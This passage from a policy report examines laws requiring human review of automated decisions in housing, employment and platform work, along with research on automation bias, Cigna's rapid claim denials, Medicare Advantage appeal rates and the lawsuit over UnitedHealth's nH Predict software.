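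Once she finds the false eviction record, she can ask for it to be corrected. She cannot demand a change to her score of 412, because the act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". The exclusion is reasonable in itself, since a firm can hardly correct a prediction the way it would correct a date of birth. But the act does not expressly require anyone to recalculate a score after correcting the data behind it, so she needs a reviewer for that.

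### What the Colorado reviewer has to do

The act calls for "meaningful human review" by someone who can approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must have training, must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not default to the software's output. The reviewer also needs enough information to understand the output's purpose and limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the main factors that produced it. The developer has to supply instructions for the review but need not disclose its source code or other trade secrets.

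For the tenant, the requirement to look at primary evidence matters most. A reviewer who reads only the screening report sees an eviction and a low score, and both seem to support the refusal. But the court record has another woman's date of birth. The management company may not hold that record and might argue that it was not "available", but in many places the company could look up the case or ask the tenant for a copy.

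It is much harder to tell whether a reviewer has defaulted to the output. A reviewer who confirms the software's result after ten seconds can write the same letter as one who thought about it for an hour. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft therefore called for a documented process. Where feasible, the reviewer would be independent of the original decision-maker, not that person's subordinate, and able to do the work without the software's help. These precautions are sensible for a bank, but a landlord with six apartments and no staff has no one else to review his decisions, so "where feasible" presumably excuses him.

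AFSA (2026), a trade association for consumer lenders, told the attorney general that firms could not responsibly set up such reviews within weeks. It has a point, since firms had to prepare while the rules were still changing. According to Crenshaw, the attorney general has said he will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations." Consumer groups worry instead that the rules are too weak. A lawyer for EPIC, a privacy group, testified in October that many of the draft rules would let firms keep avoiding responsibility.

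### Who can refuse to give a review

A Colorado firm must offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a limit that could matter more than the definition of the review.

Suppose an employer receives 50,000 applications for 100 jobs, and software saves it $15 on each application, or $750,000 in total. Each review takes half an hour and costs $20.

| Share of the 49,900 rejected applicants who ask | Reviews | Cost | Share of the savings |
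|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,495 | $49,900 | 7% |
| 50% | 24,950 | $499,000 | 67% |

At a request rate of 5%, reviewing applications by hand uses up only a small part of what the employer saved by not reading them all in the first place, so having thousands to review is a poor excuse for not doing it. At 50%, the employer has a much better argument, although a very high number of requests may be a sign that something is wrong with the software.

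"Commercially reasonable" also draws attention to the firm's costs and away from the applicant's loss, whereas Hand's formula for negligence compares the two. Seyfarth reports that the August draft listed factors for deciding what is reasonable and, in some cases, presumed in favour of a review. The final rules could direct firms to consider what the applicant stands to lose, which would make $20 seem a small expense when the decision affects someone's home.

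An applicant who is refused a review cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce it.

### Dividing the fault, and xAI's lawsuit

Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing laws against discrimination. In those cases, the act requires the court to divide fault between developer and deployer according to what each did wrong. This addresses the question of who is responsible, which also arose between SafeRent and the landlord and between Workday and its customers. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, advertised or contracted for.

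If a court awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault, the developer owes $70,000 and the landlord $30,000. If the developer has gone bankrupt, she may collect only the landlord's share, because the act does not make each of them liable for the whole sum unless existing law already does. The landlord also cannot use a contract to pass his $30,000 on to the developer, because the act voids such indemnities for discrimination claims, though it allows insurance. The ban protects small buyers from contracts that would make them pay for the developer's faults, but it also prevents them from getting the developer to agree to pay for theirs.

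The division of fault helps the hypothetical tenant only if she can show discrimination. A mix-up between two women with the same name is not discrimination, so her claim over the eviction record still depends on federal law.

In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's 2024 act, and the attorney general agreed on April 27 to suspend enforcement, according to Tech Jack Solutions. The legislature replaced the act within weeks. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the case as continuing in October. The case's effect on the new act is uncertain because xAI's complaint targeted provisions that no longer exist. Compliance lawyers are preparing for January regardless. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) treats January 1 as the real start of enforceable duties in both Colorado and California.

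### California's check before dismissal

California's SB 947 requires a human check before the decision. The governor signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026) recounts the history of SB 7, a similar bill the governor vetoed a year earlier. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 947, expected it to be the first such law in the country, according to his office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026).

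The enacted text of *SB 947* (CalMatters, 2026) forbids employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or dismiss an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the software's output must have a person corroborate the decision. If that person cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

The law doesn't define "primarily". Suppose an employer ranks its staff for dismissal with a formula that weights a productivity score at 40% and two managers' ratings at 30% each. The score is the largest single factor but less than half of the total, so a court could rule either way. An employer that wanted to avoid being covered by the law might choose its weights with this in mind.

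The duty to corroborate also has a weakness, because the law lets a reviewer check an output against the same data that produced it. Suppose a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker because her scanner recorded nothing for 47 minutes, when her supervisor had sent her to help unload a lorry. The law allows the reviewer to consult supervisors' evaluations, personnel files or interviews, any of which might reveal the truth. But he could instead open the scanner log, see the 47-minute gap and confirm the mistake in good faith. Checking the log would catch a calculation error, such as software that read 4.7 minutes as 47, but it would not show what the worker was doing.

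A reviewer under Colorado's law might not do much better. The scanner log is arguably "primary evidence" too, and the reviewer will learn about the lorry only by asking the worker or her supervisor.

When the California employer tells the worker of its decision, SB 947 also requires it to give her a separate written notice. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a contact who can tell her more, and say that she can request a description of her own data. The law thus requires human involvement, but it gives her no right to have anyone reconsider the decision, and the contact does not need any power to reinstate her.

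Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters also reproduces, covered platform workers' deactivations, entitled workers to a copy of twelve months of their data, and let workers sue for damages. Legislators removed all three provisions. The law requires the employer to prove that it complied once someone shows that it used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", a phrase left over from the old bill that no longer matches the rest of the law. An employer could argue that the burden of proof does not shift when it dismisses someone, though a judge would probably see the wording as a drafting mistake.

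California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which also apply to businesses from January 1, 2027, are broader in some ways, covering housing and contract work as well as employment. A business generally has to let people opt out of such decisions or appeal to a person who can overturn them. But the rules apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only to decisions made without proper human involvement. The underlying privacy law also exempts much of what the Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates, so it may do little for a tenant rejected because of a screening report.

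### Platform workers in Europe

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, covers the workers whom Colorado and SB 947 leave out. It applies to people who find work through a platform, and its main rules on automated management protect the self-employed as well as employees. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account.

The directive also requires the platform to give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and to provide a contact person with the competence and authority to discuss them. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, compensate her. These duties apply to decisions that software "supported" as well as those it made, so the Amsterdam driver who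 lost because Uber had interviewed him would still be entitled to reasons and a review.

A law that requires a human decision without saying how carefully the person must decide could bring back the problem of the Kraków reviewers. The duty to give reasons helps somewhat, because a reviewer who has only clicked "confirm" will struggle to write a convincing explanation. But software can now write one for the reviewer, and the worker may not notice.

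Member states had until December 2, 2026, to put the directive into national law. The GDPR applied in every member state on the same day, but a driver generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until her own country has adopted it. If her government is late, her main options are to rely on the GDPR or to sue the government for her losses.

### British and Dutch guidance

The UK's data protection regulator distinguishes human involvement before a decision from human intervention afterwards. People can claim intervention only if the involvement was not meaningful. In its guidance on AI, the regulator says involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The person has to weigh the software's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to reject the recommendation.

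This is a sensible way to decide when the safeguards apply, but it has an awkward result. Under these rules, a tenant has a right to have a decision reviewed if the letting agent merely clicked a button, but not if he properly considered her file and made an honest mistake. British law in effect treats a careful first decision as needing no appeal, although few courts treat their own judges' decisions that way.

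The Dutch authority that fined Uber has concentrated on the conditions in which reviewers work. In guidance on meaningful human intervention that it put out for consultation in 2025, it warns that time pressure and a badly designed screen can make a review symbolic even if the reviewer has full formal authority. Suppose a reviewer can confirm the software's result with one click, but has to write a page of justification and get a manager's signature to override it. He will rarely use his power to override. An inspector can check for such arrangements without guessing what the reviewer was thinking.

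### Two cases under each law

The table shows how the rules apply to the refused tenant, the warehouse worker, and a self-employed driver whom a platform removes for low ratings, assuming that an employee approved each decision after a quick look at the software's output.

| Rules | Tenant | Warehouse worker | Driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's act | Review, if commercially reasonable | Review, if commercially reasonable | Nothing |
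| California's SB 947 | Nothing | A check before dismissal, but no review | Nothing |
| Platform Work Directive | Nothing | Nothing | A human decision, reasons and a review |
| UK law | Review, if the quick look was not meaningful | The same | The same |

Only the British rules could help all three, but each of them would first have to dispute how carefully the reviewer had read their file. The worker's case shows the trade-off between checks before and after a decision. In California, someone must check the software before she loses her wages, but that person does not have to speak to her. In Colorado, she can explain about the lorry, but only after she has lost her job, and the act does not require her employer to pay her while she waits.

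The delays hurt the tenant even more. If a Colorado landlord refuses her on March 1, the notice may not arrive until March 31. If she asks for a correction the next day, the October draft gives a landlord that does not hold the disputed record 15 days, until April 16, to tell her who does (Crenshaw wants to extend this to 45 days). The screening firm then has another 30 days to investigate. The landlord does not have to keep the apartment empty in the meantime, even though a reviewer could settle the matter in five minutes by opening the court file and comparing two dates of birth.

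## What studies show about people who check machines

The new laws on human review depend on a person noticing when software is wrong. Psychologists who study automation have long doubted that people do this reliably, because people tend to trust machines too much, a tendency called automation bias. A pilot with this bias may miss a fault because no alarm sounded, or shut down a healthy engine because of a false alarm.

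The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the bias persists with newer AI tools, though its strength varies with the task, the design of the screen and whether the person has to answer for the result. In one experiment it describes, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so took extra effort or if they already thought well of AI.

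### Hiring with biased advice

Employers often say that a person looks at every application. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) cite a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. To find out what human reviewers add, they had 528 people in the United States screen résumés for 16 occupations.

In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four had similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard rounds in which a participant wasn't paying attention. Participants did the first round alone and the other three with recommendations that they believed came from AI.

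Participants showed no significant racial preference when they chose candidates on their own or with even-handed recommendations from software. When the software recommended only white candidates or only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, participants favoured the recommended group about 90% of the time. The researchers also tested a milder bias, modelled on real language models. About 74% of that software's recommendations for well-paid jobs favoured white candidates, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

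Distrusting the software did not fully protect people from its influence. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor became about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for well-paid jobs when the software recommended only non-white ones.

The 90% figure is probably higher than it would be in a real personnel department. Few participants had much experience of hiring, and because the candidates were equally good, following the software never meant choosing a weaker one. But experienced reviewers may miss the bias too. Interviewing two white candidates and one Black candidate for a single job is easy to defend. The bias shows up only when somebody counts several hundred choices, which a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot do.

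### Professionals who ignored good advice

In an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, personnel and banking professionals followed software much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 of them in Italy and Germany in 2023 and showed each one 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked a fast adder or an honest borrower.

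Some participants decided alone, while others had advice from "fair" software that ignored gender and nationality, or from "generic" software that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned people who had the generic software that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, these people followed their software as often as their colleagues followed the fair version. Neither group followed its software very often. Even when the software clearly recommended one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always taking the advice.

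That was still enough to pass on the bias. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women, but those who used the generic software favoured men. The fair software removed the gender preference but not the preference for one nationality over the other, because the professionals sometimes overrode it to suit their own tastes. In follow-up interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to overrule the software and said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness.

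The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) calls for a shift from individual overseers to oversight of the whole system, including regular checks on outcomes and giving reviewers data on how well they are doing. This conclusion is rather awkward for EU law because the study came from the European Commission's own research service.

### Caseworkers and food stamps

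A reviewer can trust software both too much and too little in a single session. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. One question was whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The 31 caseworkers who worked alone got 49% right. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were correct.

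| Accuracy of the chatbot | Accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a mediocre chatbot helped caseworkers on average, but a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy on the easiest questions by two-thirds, which means they often gave up answers they would have got right alone. Caseworkers whose chatbot was always right still scored only 65% on the hardest questions, because they rejected much of its advice.

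The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up. At work, they could have checked the policy manual, so the figures may overstate the harm a wrong suggestion would do there. The results show how reviewers perform with only the machine's answer and their own memory, roughly the position of a clerk who checks a tenant's score without seeing the court record.

### Training and experience

Training reviewers is a popular remedy, and Colorado's act requires it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested it on 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the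 researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, only that it wasn't enough to stop the errors from lowering scores. No group worked without AI, so the trial also cannot show whether bad advice was worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The review also reports that adding an explanation to the AI's advice does not reliably help and sometimes makes people trust a wrong answer more.

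Long experience helps, but less than one might hope. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results:

| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
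|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These readers could see the evidence themselves, yet even the most experienced made mistakes in more than half of the cases where the suggestion was wrong.

### When a second look helps

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better.

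Simple arithmetic helps explain this. Suppose software gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong, and a reviewer overturns a share *c* of the wrong decisions and a share *w* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of mistakes only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

If the software is wrong 5% of the time, *c* must be more than 19 times *w*. A reviewer who wrongly overturns 2% of the good decisions has to catch more than 38% of the bad ones just to break even. But suppose he reviews only the decisions that people dispute, and 40% of those are wrong. Then *c* only has to be more than one and a half times *w*, so he breaks even by catching just over 3% of the mistakes. A mediocre reviewer can therefore do harm when he checks everything and good when he hears complaints. (The calculation treats a wrongful refusal and a wrongful acceptance as equally bad. Someone who thinks refusals are worse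 would accept a less accurate reviewer.)

Reviewers also do better with evidence of their own. In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked members of the public to predict how defendants would behave if released before trial. Participants saw only a short description of each defendant and, in some cases, a risk score. Those who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they also anchored on the score, and that in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in their decisions.

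The staff of a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did much better. Software there scored the risk to each child a caller reported, and a technical fault made some scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even where overruling the software required a supervisor's approval. They could compare each score with the caller's account and other records. The study covers only one office and one fault, but the decisions were real, unlike those in most of the experiments.

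Software can also direct a reviewer to the evidence. In debt cases, courts often rule for the creditor by default because the debtor never replied, and somebody has to check that the creditor's paperwork is in order. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant that cited documents to support its findings. The assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut their review time by 24% to 34%, depending on the requirement they were checking. Reviewers can open a cited page to see whether it supports a finding, which they can't do when the software gives only a numerical score.

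Having reviewers form their own view before they see the machine's output gave no overall advantage in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026). The trial had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases. They scored 85% if they saw the output of a specially designed AI system first, 82% if they assessed the case themselves first, and 75% with conventional resources only. The AI alone scored 87%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored about nine points higher than those who saw it second.

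One likely reason is that this AI was usually right, so being swayed by it usually helped. The trial is therefore weak evidence about cases where the software is wrong, which are the ones that matter to a refused applicant. The doctors also influenced the AI. When they entered their diagnoses first, the AI's supposedly independent list included all of them in 48% of the sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An employer that wants independent opinions from a reviewer and the software has to hide each one's opinion from the other.

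Time and authority also affect how well people check machines. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that people monitor automation worst when other tasks compete for their attention, and that practice alone does not fix this. The Allegheny staff show that people will overrule software even when it takes some trouble, but the labelling experiment suggests that every extra form will deter some of them.

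### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Cigna, a large American health insurer, used software to check claims against a list of the tests and procedures it considered acceptable for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match, a company doctor signed the refusal. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) reports that the doctors signed without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said. Over two months in 2022, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

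These doctors had more training than almost any reviewer in the experiments, and on paper they could have approved any claim. But this authority was of little use because they never saw a reason to overrule the software. Their only evidence was the mismatch, they had no time to look for more, and the software had produced its answer before they could form a view.

Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for routine tests and didn't deny anyone care, because it took place after treatment. That fairly answers the charge that patients went untreated, but patients still have to pay for the tests they've had.

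In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a proposed class action by Cigna customers proceed. Their plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was medically necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had broken that promise by relying on the software. The ruling suggests that a company can get into trouble if it promises that a person will make a decision and that person only signs off on it, though like the early rulings against Workday, it does not establish the facts.

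### The reviewer who takes the blame

In 2019 Ben Wagner, a technology policy researcher, used the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like this, in which a person is present only as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism". He warned that rules written for fully automated decisions may not apply to them, as the dispute over Uber's reviewers in Kraków also showed.

*No Robo Bosses Act* (SmarterArticles, 2026) connects the idea with Amazon's Baltimore warehouse, where the company dismissed roughly 300 of about 2,500 full-time staff for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A lawyer for Amazon had written that its system generated warnings and dismissals "without input from supervisors". Amazon later denied that it dismissed people automatically and said that supervisors could override the system. Both statements could be true if supervisors could override the system but hardly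 ever did, and the number of overrides would help to show whether that was the case.

Also in 2019, the researcher Madeleine Elish gave the name "moral crumple zone" to situations in which the nearest employee takes the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The only person at the controls was a safety operator, whose job was to watch and take over if necessary. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept misclassifying her, because its designers had not prepared it for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It first warned the operator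 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as long as a person takes to react. By then the car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The operator was looking down, allegedly at her phone, and prosecutors charged her but not Uber.

She was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had designed a job that people do badly. A landlord could do something similar by putting a clerk's name on every refusal and dismissing the clerk when a bad one is discovered. Vicarious liability only partly prevents this. The landlord has to pay for the clerk's unlawful mistakes, but can still blame the clerk and keep the software.

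### How much the reviewer can ask and change

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both the Uber operator and a doctor who argues with an AI system for ten minutes. Chiodo and colleagues separate such jobs with an idea from the theory of computation, where a program can pause and put a question to an outside source. They treat the person as that source and ask how many of her answers could really change the result. A route planner provides an example of each role:

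- In "trivial monitoring", the planner offers one route, and the driver can only accept or reject it. She can stop the process but not improve the result.
- In "endpoint action", the planner works out several routes and the driver chooses one. She makes one real choice, after the software has finished.
- In "involved interaction", the driver and the planner work on the route together. She says when she wants to leave and where she wants to stop, and each answer affects what the planner does next.

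A question counts only if different answers can lead to different results, so an employer can't give a reviewer a real role by making them tick twenty boxes that don't affect the software's decision.

The paper argues that European data protection law accepts a single human choice at the end of the process and should encourage more. In the hypothetical tenant's case, a clerk who sees only her score of 412 can confirm the refusal or stop it. If the software asked him whether the eviction record had the right date of birth, and recalculated the score when he answered no, he could correct the mistake without overriding the software.

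Involving the person more makes it easier to see what went into a decision but harder to tell who was at fault when the result is wrong, as when the software asks the clerk thirty questions. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable. The difficulty of assigning fault matters a good deal to the clerk, who may lose his job if he is blamed. It matters less to the tenant if the management company has to answer for both the clerk and the software, because she can leave the company to work out which of them was at fault. She still has a problem if the questions came from one firm and the answers from another.

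### Whether the law should still require a person

Ben Green concluded in 2022 that rules on human oversight often do harm, after examining more than forty government policies that required it. He found that people mostly cannot do the checking the policies expect of them, as his own experiments with Chen had suggested. He also argued that the policies legitimise bad systems, because an agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. Green would make an agency justify using the software at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and submit both to public scrutiny before it starts.

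Green's proposal would have stopped some poor systems. An agency that spends millions on software can afford to test its reviewers, but a landlord with six apartments can't, so the developer would have to do it for him. The proposal also operates before anyone has applied for anything, so it offers little to someone like Catherine Taylor in Arkansas, who needed a person to correct her file.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) criticise legislators for assuming that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The combination can also create new weaknesses. For example, a doctor who would have got a diagnosis right alone may get it wrong when using a machine. They also show that the law sometimes encourages firms to add a person for bad reasons,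 such as shielding a decision from challenge. They do not argue for or against having a person involved.

"Humans in the Loop," by Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, recommends deciding what the person is for. It lists nine roles, and the skills needed for one may be useless for another. Someone who corrects errors needs records and time, while someone who is there to protect an applicant's dignity needs to listen to her. A person can also be there to slow the process down, to take responsibility, to keep things running when the software fails, or simply because lawmakers want to preserve a job. The paper points to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models for regulating people and machines together. Regulators in those fields pay attention to training, equipment and working conditions, whereas many rules on automated decisions require little more than a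 person's presence.

Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, goes further and concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to make decisions accurate or to protect dignity. He wants the law to support human agency in other ways besides putting a person in the loop. Governments have moved the other way. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *From digital rights to international human rights* discusses the right to a human decision-maker as an emerging human right. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States are among those that have endorsed such a right.

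The ICML paper separates three rights that often share the name, and the experiments bear on each of them differently:

- A right to contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer. Automation bias is a real danger here, because the reviewer usually knows what the software decided. But he sees disputed cases, where even a fairly weak reviewer can do more good than harm.
- A right to opt out and have a person decide instead. This avoids automation bias if the person never sees the software's output. The applicant gets human errors and prejudices in exchange, which may be a bad bargain where the software is more accurate.
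- A right to keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. This makes the same exchange for everyone, including people who would have preferred the machine.

The paper argues that governments must solve several practical problems before they introduce such a right. One is that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is already unclear. A tenant who opts out of automated screening may get a letting agent who pastes her file into a chatbot and asks for an assessment. The agent makes the decision, but the caseworkers' results suggest he may well repeat the chatbot's mistake. The problem is worst for the rights to opt out and to exclude machines, which require a decision made without AI. A right to contest can still work when the line is somewhat unclear, provided that the reviewer looks at evidence the software did not have.

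The case for that narrower right is stronger than the experiments might suggest. Participants mostly judged the same material as the software, before any decision took effect, and the people they judged could not speak to them. The tenant can tell a reviewer that the eviction belongs to another woman and show her own date of birth. Huq doubts that a wish to be heard supports a general right to a human decision, but in the tenant's case a hearing also supplies the missing fact.

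## How many people appeal, and how many win

A review can help the refused tenant only if she asks for one, and most people in her position never do. The number of mistakes that survive an appeals process depends on four quantities:

Wrong decisions left standing = *D* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

Here *D* is the number of decisions, *e* is the share that are wrong, *a* is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and *s* is the share of their appeals that succeed. Suppose a firm refuses 1,000 people, 300 of them wrongly. If 10% of those refused appeal, and 90% of the appellants who were wrongly refused win, the firm corrects 27 of the wrong refusals (300 × 0.1 × 0.9) and leaves 273 in place.

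Perfect reviewers would correct only three more errors, while persuading another 10% of people to appeal would correct 27 more. Colorado's rules on training and primary evidence, like most of the experiments on people who check machines, concern *s*, but in this example nearly all the uncorrected errors remain because *a* is low.

### Refusals in Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. About half of those enrolled get it through private insurers, in plans called Medicare Advantage. These insurers usually require approval before they will pay for expensive care, a step known as prior authorization.

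The fullest national figures are in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), from the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), looks more closely at admissions to skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest data, for 2025. These figures don't separate refusals influenced by software from other refusals.

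| Requests | Refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Medicare Advantage insurers, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Nursing facility admissions, 19 insurers, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% |
| Non-urgent requests, six largest insurers, 2025 | 12% | Not reported | 67% |

In 2024 insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients and their doctors appealed about 470,000 of those refusals and won about 380,000 of the appeals at least partly. Nobody challenged the other 3.6 million refusals. The success rate in the 2025 row is lower, at 67%, but that row leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop doesn't mean that appeals have become harder to win.

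The 95% success rate covers only the nursing facility refusals that patients appealed, so it doesn't show how many of all refusals were wrong. Of every 1,000 refusals, patients appealed 180 and won 171, and nobody reconsidered the other 820. The share of refusals that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 17%, if all 820 were right, to 99%, if all 820 were wrong. Patients and doctors presumably appeal the cases they expect to win, which would put the true share nearer 17%, but some of the sickest patients may have strong cases and be too ill to pursue them.

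An auditor could narrow the range by checking a small random sample of the unchallenged refusals. If 40 out of 200 were wrong, the estimated error rate among unchallenged refusals would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. The overall share of wrong refusals would then be between 29% and 38%. The inspector general recommended that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on individual requests, which would make such checks easier. The administrators did not explicitly accept or reject the inspector general's recommendations.

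A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first decision was careless. As KFF points out, the doctor may have left out a document and then sent it with the appeal. The refusal would then have been reasonable given the information the insurer had, even though the patient needed the care.

The success rate also depends on how willing an insurer is to reverse its own decision, because the insurer decides the first appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer stands by its refusal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, which may encourage insurers to concede weak cases early. Insurers reversed a smaller share of appealed refusals in 2025 in two other parts of the American system that lack this automatic review. The share was 47% in Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplaces where people buy their own insurance.

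Success rates also vary by type of care. According to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, when patients appealed refusals to cover stays in long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36% of them. Insurers may have made better initial decisions about these stays, or they may have fought harder to avoid paying for them because they are expensive.

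An insurer can profit from refusing valid claims even if it grants every appeal. Suppose 100 patients are each entitled to $10,000 of care, and the insurer refuses them all. If 18 appeal and all 18 win, the insurer pays $180,000 instead of $1 million. A lawsuit against the country's largest health insurer alleges something close to this.

### The lawsuit over nH Predict

In November 2023, members of UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans and the families of members who had died sued the company over nH Predict. The software belongs to its subsidiary naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay. According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million patients, and predicts how much care the patient should need. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used these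 predictions to override patients' doctors, told staff to keep nursing facility stays within 1% of the predicted length, and disciplined or dismissed staff who did not.

Two numbers from the complaint have spread widely. The first is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. Later in the complaint, this turns out to be the share of refusals reversed when patients appeal, which the plaintiffs believe is over 90%. That is a success rate among patients who appeal, which can't be converted into an error rate for the software. The second number is the share of policyholders who appeal, about 0.2%. It comes from a study of marketplace insurance in 2021, not Medicare Advantage, where the appeal rate in 2024 was more than fifty times higher.

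UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to refuse care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the software as a tool that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. The company's roughly 2,000 care coordinators, who include nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but cannot refuse it. They pass doubtful cases to about 122 doctors, who the company says decide each one individually without relying on the software.

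But the company itself says that coordinators also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in a nursing facility. The software can therefore influence when a patient's coverage comes into question, even if a doctor always makes the decision. Whether any patients have lost care as a result depends on how independent the doctors are.

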